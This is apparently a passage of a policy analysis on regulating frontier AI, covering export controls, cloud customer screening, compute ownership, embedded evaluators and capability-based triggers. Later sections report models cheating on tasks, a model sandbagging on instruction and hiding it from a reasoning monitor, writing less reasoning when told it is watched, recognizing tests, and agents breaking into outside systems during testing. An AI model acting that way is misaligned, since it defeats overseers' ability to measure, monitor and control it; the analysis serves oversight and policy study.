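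The rule's interpretation of past requirements is more contentious. Since November 17, 2023, section 744.23 has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a covered country. The agency now says this requirement always covered exports on behalf of such an entity, for example when the entity was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, with more than half of the computing capacity. It advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

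"For an entity" can mean that in ordinary English. If a data center buys 5,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them, we can reasonably say the data center bought them for that company. The 2009 advice concerned the service and didn't necessarily cover the earlier shipment of chips to the provider.

But the agency did little to make this reading clear. In its May 2025 guidance, summarized by Mondaq, it treated training a model for a Chinese company as a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. That would be an odd label if such training often needed a license anyway, although the red flag could also apply to customers using less than half of a site.

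Companies were also unsure whether the 2023 control still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The agency had moved the part covering the most tightly controlled chips into its diffusion framework, then stopped enforcing the framework. It did not confirm until 2026 that the control still applied. The National Law Review calls the agency's position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls its claims about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the old advice has good reason to contest a penalty, but it may not want to be the test case.

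### If the cloud uses Chinese or optical chips

Section 744.24 governs a service, but only when that service uses listed chips under US jurisdiction. A Malaysian provider that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company needs a license. If it rents out 2,000 machines of another kind, whether it needs a license depends on where they came from and their classification on the export list, even if the Chinese company does the same work.

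Huawei's Ascend chips are fast enough to be on the list. US officials claim jurisdiction over many chips made abroad with American technology, so they may be able to argue that section 744.24 covers a Malaysian cloud that runs on Ascend chips. Enforcement would be difficult, because the screening duty relies on American suppliers refusing to ship until they have seen the data center's customer checks, and Huawei has no reason to ask for them. US officials could still blacklist the provider, which would hurt one that also needs Nvidia chips but have much less effect on one that buys everything in China.

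The first problem with an optical processor is that the list may not cover it. If the chip has no agreed TPP, or its maker can argue that it isn't covered, it doesn't count toward the 12 million. The agency could notify the maker of an American optical chip directly that certain sales need a license, but it couldn't do this for a chip that a European company designed and made without American technology. The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't change this, because it too would apply only to items subject to US export rules.

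A government that regulates its own cloud companies avoids the problem. Because the providers operate in Malaysia, for example, its government could require them to identify customers above a certain size, whatever chips those customers rented, and could fine or close any provider that refused. But customers could move to a country without such a rule, which is why both papers on screening call international agreement essential in the long run.

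### Share of a site or size of the bill

A screening law also needs a way to decide which customers are large. The agency's 50% test for past conduct shows how this could work without TPP. If a customer rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 identical machines, its share is 60%, whether the machines are H100s or optical processors. If a data center has several kinds of chip, the provider could compare electricity use instead.

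A test based on a customer's share of a site has a weakness, because it ignores the site's size. The 50% test covers the customer with 600 H100s, even though its 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold. It does not cover a customer with 40,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a larger site, who has 633 million TPP but only a 40% share. An operator could also lower a customer's share by adding machines for other customers or, if the test counted electricity, by putting old servers in the same building.

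A threshold based on spending would catch the customer at the larger site. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100 per hour, renting 758 H100s for a 30-day month costs about $1.4 million. A rule could require ownership checks and a report for any customer that spends more than $1 million a month on AI computing. The provider already knows how much each customer spends, and it doesn't need to know how the chips work.

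However, officials would have to lower the spending limit as computing prices fall to keep covering the same customers. If prices halve every two years, $1 million buys four times as much computing after four years. Spending is also easy to understate when the provider and customer belong to the same corporate group. A Chinese parent company could let its AI subsidiary use a foreign data center for free and recover the cost elsewhere. A law could require providers to value such services at market prices, but a chip that nobody else rents has no market price.

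A combination of tests would be harder to evade. Providers could report any customer that spends more than $1 million a month, uses more than half of a site or draws more than 1 megawatt. Each test uses information available for any chip, and a customer that hides its spending would still appear in the electricity figures. The tests would also catch film studios and weather services, so officials would have to check what each customer does before acting. They could use TPP or a timed job at that stage, when only a few cases are left.

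### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers store trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, and some will object to any monitoring. *Governing Through the Cloud* answers that providers can estimate the size and type of a job without reading the customer's files. That is convincing for billing records, but less so for detailed network and power measurements, which could reveal when a customer is training a new model. Many providers compete with their customers. Amazon, for example, rents out computing power and also develops its own models. A rule could limit who sees the measurements and how long the provider keeps them.

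Section 744.24 raises another privacy problem because it sends information up the supply chain. A Malaysian cloud company that buys TPUs may have to show its customer checks to Google, which runs a competing cloud. An independent auditor could inspect the records and tell the seller only whether the data center had complied. It is doubtful that this would satisfy the rule, which calls for the seller to obtain the information and be able to provide it to the agency.

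The cost of screening depends mainly on how many customers providers have to check. Suppose a provider has 20,000 customers, only 40 of which rent more than 100 accelerators, and a full ownership check costs $500. Checking every customer would cost $10 million, while checking only those 40 would cost $20,000. Egan and Heim's threshold would keep the number of checks small. Section 744.24 has a threshold for licenses, but its ownership question applies to all of a data center's customers, because the operator can't add up the Chinese customers until it knows which ones they are.

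Customers could evade the cheaper approach by splitting their orders. A company could set up 50 shell companies that rent 80 accelerators each, giving it 4,000 without a full check. To catch this, a provider could run a basic check on every customer for shared payment details, addresses and directors, and investigate the owners only when several accounts seem connected or one grows large. Banks do roughly this, and neither kind of check requires the provider to know anything about the chips.

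Providers also worry that customers will leave for competitors that ask fewer questions. While most advanced accelerators are American, a customer that needs thousands of them may find few such competitors. A Chinese company that loses its account in Malaysia can try to rent Ascend chips at home, but it will compete for them with every other company in the same position. If Chinese chips become plentiful, American providers will lose this protection.

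## What if frontier developers own their machines?

Customer screening works only when one company rents machines from another. A developer that trains on its own machines has no provider to check who owns the developer, keep its invoices or close its account. Google, Meta and xAI already train mostly on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent, but both have begun to lease whole sites, so screening could cover less and less frontier training even if the chips never changed.

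### Where five developers get their compute

Google designs TPUs for its own data centers and rents them to other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk has said SpaceX will use only Nvidia chips in its AI data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. Meta buys chips from Nvidia, is preparing to deploy its own and has promised Amazon billions of dollars, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia faces its biggest threat yet* (2026).

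OpenAI has relied on hyperscalers and other partners, but in August 2026 it arranged its first direct lease of a data center campus, in Pike County, Ohio. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment.

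Anthropic has the most varied supply. Besides Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it rents from SpaceX and from Lambda and Nscale, two clouds that mainly rent out AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware found in the company's share-offering documents that it also leases TPUs through Broadcom. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide buildings, electricity and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, the company wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it.

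| Developer | Where it gets compute | Chips | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centers | Its own TPUs | November 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX's own data centers | Nvidia | August 2026 |
| Meta | Its own data centers, plus a deal with Amazon | Nvidia, with its own chips to follow | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Hyperscalers and partners; leased Ohio campus from 2028 | Nvidia, with AMD chips and its own on order | August to November 2026 |
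| Anthropic | Hyperscalers, SpaceX, specialist clouds, leased chips and sites | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia, with more AMD chips due in 2027 | October 2026 |

### Rules written around Nvidia

Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan added up the computing deals that leading developers have announced for 2026 or later. In *The Icarus Files*, first published on November 14, 2026, he put Nvidia's share at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. His revised version gives 28%, according to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026).

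The two figures measure different things, so they don't show how far Nvidia's share has fallen. As Exame explains, the older number (83% in the revised report) is Nvidia's share of revenue from AI chips, while the 28% is a share of announced gigawatts. Developers may never build some of that capacity, and a gigawatt of one chip can do more work than a gigawatt of another. Nvidia still supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Hindustan Times.

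The revised numbers still show how much a rule's coverage depends on how it names chips. The deals total about 43.9 gigawatts, of which Nvidia has 12.1. A rule that listed Nvidia products would cover 28% of the total. A rule for "GPUs", the term in Malaysia's planned disclosure law, would also cover AMD's 8 gigawatts, bringing the share to 46%. The remaining 54% consists of Trainium, TPUs, Cerebras processors and custom chips made with Broadcom. A rule based on TPP could cover these too, since they are all digital chips.

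### Four arrangements

A developer can rent machines by the hour, have a cloud company run a whole site for it, put its own machines in leased space, or own everything.

| Arrangement | Who can identify the user | Who sees the workload | Who could refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting by the hour | Cloud company | Cloud company, in outline | Cloud company, at once |
| Dedicated site run by a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, in outline | Cloud company, if the contract allows |
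| Developer's machines in leased space | Landlord | Developer; landlord sees electricity use | Landlord, if the lease allows; chip seller, for new chips |
| Full ownership | Utility and suppliers know the owner | Developer | Utility; chip seller, for new chips |

Frontier developers seem to rent little of their compute by the hour. Anthropic told investors that it buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has, usually at a higher price per unit. A cloud company can suspend a customer who rents this way the same day, but it may see little of what the customer is doing. SemiAnalysis classifies OpenAI and Anthropic as wholesale "bare metal" users, whose providers have to infer from electricity use and network traffic whether they are training a model.

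Dedicated sites are more typical. Anthropic uses hundreds of thousands of chips in several US data centers through Amazon's Project Rainier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026*. Amazon knows who the user is. Other deals involve more companies. Anthropic has contracted for about 350 megawatts from Lambda at a Texas site that Hut 8 is developing, and Nvidia both supplies the chips and invests in Lambda, according to World Journal's *Nvidia揭Anthropic共有1800億美元算力大單 AI行情點火能否力挽狂瀾？*. If a law required the site's owner to name its customer, Hut 8 could comply by naming only Lambda.

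Refusing service to a dedicated site also takes longer. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, enough to rent about 1.7 million H100s at the $2.50 per H100-hour assumed earlier. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, that many H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about two days, so Anthropic could do a great deal of training during the notice period. A law could require faster suspension. Without one, a provider that suspended service on its own suspicion might face a huge claim for breach of contract.

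Data center landlords know less than cloud companies do about what their customers run. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky among Anthropic's commitments. Like any colocation operator, a landlord has no reason to know which models its tenant is training, and it can't normally cut off a tenant that pays its rent.

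The machines a developer treats as its own may also belong to another company. In a $63 billion deal announced on October 26, 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. A reporting law that covered only the owner of the machines would apply to a financing company that may know nothing about AI training. Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem by covering anyone who "acquired, developed or possessed" a large cluster. A new law could go further and explicitly cover whoever decides what the machines run.

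Google is the clearest case of full ownership because it also designs its chips. Broadcom and TSMC could stop supplying new TPUs, but they couldn't switch off the ones Google already has. Google's electricity supplier could shut those down by cutting power, at least at sites that can't generate enough of their own.

### Reports from developers and landlords

The simplest substitute for a provider's records is a report from the developer, which works under all four arrangements. A chip rating is needed only if the law requires a total in operations or TPP. A developer can list its sites, their electricity use and the number of machines of each type without one.

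Anthropic's share-offering documents show what a company will disclose when the law requires it, and what it leaves out. They list the suppliers, the chips and the length of the contracts. The October version left the total commitment blank, but an updated version gives it as $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News. The October version also didn't break the commitment down by chip or in gigawatts, or explain how Anthropic divides its compute between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials would need to ask for such details separately. The public has no comparable document from OpenAI, which has postponed its share offering until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

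If a developer rents its computing, officials could check its report against the provider's invoices. If it owns its machines, its invoices show only what it bought. Officials could compare its report with the utility's meter readings or visit the site, but neither would confirm how much of the computing went into training.

A law could require landlords and site operators to report, independently of their tenants, the name and monthly electricity use of every tenant that draws more than 1 megawatt, whatever chips the tenant has.

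A landlord's duty to report would have to survive a sale of the building. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) describes a guarantee, filed for the first building at OpenAI's Ohio campus, that lets the landlord sell the building together with the lease. If only the original landlord had to report, the reports could end with the sale. Putting the duty on whoever operates the site would prevent this. But if the developer owns and runs the site, the landlord's report would just be another report from the developer.

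### Conditions from chip sellers

In November 2026, CNBC reported that Nvidia would not, for now, sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* says CNBC cited two people familiar with private communications. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Financial Times had earlier reported that Nvidia verbally advised data center customers to direct at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers in future contracts.

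The condition doesn't need a TPP rating, because a cloud company can count its GPUs. But it has the same weakness as the export agency's 50% test, since a large enough company could rent tens of thousands of GPUs to Chinese customers and stay under half.

The condition also depends on the brand of chip. A cloud company that buys only TPUs doesn't need Nvidia's approval. Nvidia has told partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system if they want to keep their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, but that system is unlikely to track a competitor's accelerators.

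The 50% limit has no effect on a developer that uses all its GPUs itself. Nvidia could ask for more, and it has leverage over xAI and OpenAI's Ohio campus, which plan to use no other supplier. It seems to have tried something similar with cloud companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had told some of them to lease GPUs only to customers it approved, in return for guaranteed revenue. Some objected, and people inside Nvidia worried about antitrust law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia denied pausing the program.

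Developers can also switch away from a strict chip seller more easily than before. An unnamed frontier developer told Cembalest that adapting and deploying models on AMD GPUs, which once took six to twelve months, could take three days with help from its own AI model. This is one company's account, and installing thousands of new machines still takes much longer. But if other developers can adapt even roughly as fast, sellers' conditions would work only if Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all imposed them. A government could require that by law, but it would need a list of the chips whose sellers must comply, and Google could still supply itself with its own chips.

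### Evaluators inside the company

Unlike a landlord or a chip seller, evaluators who work inside a developer can see the workload. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Since October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can require redactions in a few defined categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

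These evaluators could ask an engineer whether a cluster is training a model, or read the training plan, without knowing how the chips work. Checking a compute total may be harder, because the usual formula depends on the model's parameter count, which may be among the architecture details that METR can't normally see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share such details when there is a strong reason.

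OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they don't replace a cloud provider's record of how much compute OpenAI uses.

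Both schemes are voluntary, and the companies have considerable control over what outsiders see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Evaluators also can't stop a training run. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but those examiners work for an authority with legal powers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. A law could give evaluators guaranteed access and legal powers, but their number would still limit how much they could read.

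### Does it matter if nobody screens Google?

Regulators can tell who runs Google's data centers without screening, which was arguably meant for little-known customers. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, allegedly gained access to 2,300 Nvidia GPUs by renting servers in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Tom's Hardware. If each GPU has the rating of a B200, that is about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the November limit. Checking the customer's ownership could have exposed the arrangement.

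This argument is mostly right for export controls. Its weakness there is that little-known companies can own machines too. An unknown company could buy 4,000 H100s through a reseller and install them in leased space, where they would draw about 5 megawatts. It would have no cloud provider, so only the seller and the landlord could ask who controlled the company.

Even a well-known developer's sites may also be hard to identify. In August, Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed AI company in a computing deal with Volta. Forkast reported that Anthropic declined to comment and that Reuters could not verify the customer's identity. Without reports from landlords or developers, a regulator might have to rely on the same press stories.

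The argument is harder to assess for accidents and misuse. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Claude models got into the systems of outside organizations. Everyone knew who the developers were, so a cloud company checking who owned them would not have prevented either incident. Losing the provider's identity check matters little for this kind of harm, and evaluators with access to the tests are more relevant.

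When developers own their machines, there is no second company that can stop the machines and confirm that they have stopped. That safeguard may have been weak for the largest customers anyway, because their cloud providers have conflicting interests. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and compete with it, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) describes. Refusing service would cost them revenue but might help their own models, so a regulator would have reason to distrust a decision either to refuse service or to continue it.

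One provider's refusal might not stop the work anyway. If Microsoft alone refused service, Anthropic could move its most important work elsewhere. Forkast argues that no single landlord, cloud company or hardware vendor controls Anthropic's compute, though this is too strong for hardware, because TPUs account for about half the value of the deals in Anthropic's share-offering documents. To stop a training run, a government would have to order every provider to cut off service or order the developer itself to stop. If the developer owns its machines, only the order to the developer would apply.

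## Can a model's capabilities replace compute as the trigger?

Under a capability trigger, a government decides whether to order a developer to stop training, or to take precautions first, based on what tests show the model can do rather than how much arithmetic went into training it. If a model can break into well-defended computer systems, the rule covers it whether its developer trained it on GPUs or on optical machines, and nobody has to decide what counts as an operation.

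A capability trigger can also cover models that stay below a compute threshold. The student model in the distillation example was well below the EU threshold, but a good test would detect any dangerous ability it had picked up from its parent.

### Abilities, tests, passing levels and duties

Whoever writes a capability-based rule has to name a dangerous ability, choose tests for it, set a threshold and attach duties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rulebook for dangerous models, does all four.

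It starts from severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then tracks three kinds of ability that could lead there: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Working with tools but without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
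- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

The tests are either automated or "deep dives", which are slower and include attempts by human experts. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so a high score alone doesn't determine whether the model has reached that level.

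A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. A government could write the ability and the tests into law without that exception.

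California's SB 53 already gives company frameworks some legal force. It requires the larger developers it covers to publish a framework and lets them define its capability thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices match the California law and the EU's code of practice.

### How the EU can designate a model

The EU's heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

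The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who help enforce the Act. The panel must give reasons for an alert, but the Commission makes the decision.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

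- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

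Only one of these criteria mentions floating-point operations, and it allows other measures in their place. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained entirely on analog machines.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing level for any test, so a developer could dispute almost any designation. Ansari reports Carey's related criticism that a trigger as loose as "systemic risk" makes the law uncertain and leaves private companies to define much of the risk. The Commission and the panel also have to know that a model exists to designate it, and a developer doesn't have to notify them if the model's training compute is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

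### Within a year of the best models

The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the leading ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison in its proposal for independent audits of leading developers. The audits would cover general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A "system" includes the software around the model.

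Suppose the best model today scores 160 on some general index, and the best a year ago scored 145. The definition covers every model that scores 145 or more. A year from now the threshold will be 160, and a model that scores 150 will no longer be covered, even though its capabilities have not changed.

Brundage and colleagues point out that the definition would cover very few systems if progress slowed. If next year's best model scored 163, the definition would cover only models scoring between 160 and 163. They also acknowledge that a specialized system can be dangerous in one field and still score badly on general tests, and suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

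A relative definition suits audits of the leading companies, whatever chips they use, but not a rule about an ability such as helping to design viruses, because that ability remains dangerous after the leading companies have built more capable models. Brundage and colleagues also concede that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why lawmakers prefer them.

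### How OpenAI classified Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The decision took about four weeks.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. The announcement included no scores. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

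Before it had a final answer, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which Astra could operate tools. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

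On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. The company cited automated tests and expert trials, which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in detail.

The automated evidence included ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

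In the expert trials, OpenAI's security staff told Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The staff could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra ran its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The staff then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

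Some evidence suggested that Astra hadn't reached the Critical threshold. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The test conditions differed, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and Irregular didn't. Still, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert trials covered two. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still only High.

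OpenAI made both decisions itself, and the framework doesn't require any outside authority to agree. Neither announcement names the person or committee that decided. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. According to the system card, leadership determined that Astra was safe enough to release, a separate finding, after a recommendation from the group.

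The case is encouraging in that the company applied a vague threshold against its commercial interest, but the duties were less settled than the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress.

### The result comes late

By August 7, OpenAI was already using Astra internally, so someone could have stolen it before the company knew how dangerous it was. Testing can also cause harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation showed in July. Before training, a developer can only forecast capabilities.

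Belfield suggests relying on forecasts of a model's capabilities. Before a large training run, the developer would submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the capabilities it expects the model to have. Officials could then review the case before training starts, though they would be reviewing a prediction.

A law could instead require tests during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. That precaution applies before anyone knows the test results, so it doesn't depend on a capability trigger.

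Tests during a training run need a schedule, and the schedule may make the rule depend on hardware again. If the law requires a monthly test, a cluster ten times as fast as today's will do ten months' worth of today's training between tests. The law could instead require a test each time the total number of training operations doubles, but then someone would still have to count operations.

### One model, several scores

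OpenAI could weigh conflicting evidence because its threshold is a description rather than a number. A law with fixed numerical thresholds would be more predictable, but the same model can receive very different scores.

In June 2026, METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes in half of its attempts. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. If a law set a 40-hour threshold, whether it covered Sol would depend on which scoring method was used.

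Evaluators have reasonable arguments for scoring a cheat as either a pass or a fail. Cheating on a programming task isn't evidence that a model can program. But if the model cheated by finding a hole in the test software, it used some of the skill that worries a cybersecurity regulator.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with unexplained rules, depended on the software that connected the model to the puzzles. It scored 62.7% with the standard version and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. The standard version is fairer for comparing companies, but the other better shows how much the model can do with good tools, which is what a regulator wants to know. OpenAI's framework calls for the best available software in its own tests for this reason. But if the law uses the higher score, an outside programmer could push an existing model over the legal threshold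 by writing better software for it, and the law would have to specify whether the programmer or the developer is then responsible for complying.

The way refusals are scored can also change whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%, but declined to answer many others fully. Counting those as correct raises the score to 54, or 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

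| Test | Results | Fixed line | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | 40 hours (invented) | Scoring of cheats |
| ARC-AGI-3, Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% | 80% (invented) | Test software |
| Biological know-how, Astra | 63.3% or 90% | 80% (OpenAI's own) | Scoring of refusals |

A law could specify the software and scoring for each test, but it would also need to keep up with progress in AI. About 14 months after the launch of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish the leading models. Legislation can take longer than that to pass and come into force, as New York's RAISE Act did.

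A rule would still cover every model above its threshold, such as 50% on Tier 4, after models had saturated the test. But the test could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. OpenAI had this problem with Astra, and it retired both of the tests it had used to identify High cyber capability because newer models had saturated them.

FrontierMath also measures an ability that isn't dangerous in itself, so a legislator who used it as a trigger would be assuming that models good at mathematics tend to have dangerous abilities too. Even tests designed around a danger involve some guesswork. In one, models predict how mutations change the function of a human protein, as a proxy for designing a more harmful germ. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. The company admits that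 choosing the threshold was difficult.

Legislators could name the capability in the law and let an agency choose and replace the tests. The agency could then respond to a saturated or faulty test within months. Developers would be less certain where the threshold was, and they could challenge the agency's choices in court, but a test score written into the statute would probably be out of date by the time the law took effect.

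### Models that recognize tests

A capability trigger relies on the model doing its best when tested. A model that recognizes a test could instead deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so avoid the trigger. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, the share of cases in which the model recognized a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Recognition alone doesn't make a result wrong, though, and a model might try harder when it knows it is being graded.

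OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform by instructing it to. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the instruction lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would fall below a legal threshold of 75%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not be able to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

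Those results show what Astra can do when instructed. They don't show that it sandbags unprompted, but they make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. They also make it harder to measure from a model's written reasoning how often it recognizes tests. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model wrote much less of it, and some of its successful attacks came with no written reasoning. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may be recognizing fewer of them or just not writing it down.

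Testers can respond by training a copy of the model on similar tasks, which tends to bring out abilities it isn't showing, or by using a conservative upper estimate of its abilities in place of the measured score. Compute thresholds don't have this problem, because a model can't change how many operations went into training it.

### How much should the tester spend?

Whether a model is found to meet a capability trigger depends on how much inference the tester pays for, even though the trigger doesn't mention chips. The framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In the browser trial, Astra worked with up to 64 helper agents and first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after 24 hours would have recorded a failure.

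Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing some attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

> 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 23% in five attempts and 92% in 50. Suppose a law applies to models with more than a 50% chance of success in a ten-hour test. If the model can make five attempts in that time, a chip that runs it ten times as fast allows 50, which can move the same model from well below the threshold to well above it. Whether a model "can" do a task therefore has no clear answer unless the law specifies a testing budget.

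The law could set the budget in hours, money or tokens. A budget in hours allows more attempts as chips get faster, and a budget in money allows more as computing gets cheaper. Better models also achieve more on the same budget. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

A budget in tokens doesn't depend on the chip, but it assumes that a model reasons in tokens, which is becoming less true. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person under four minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

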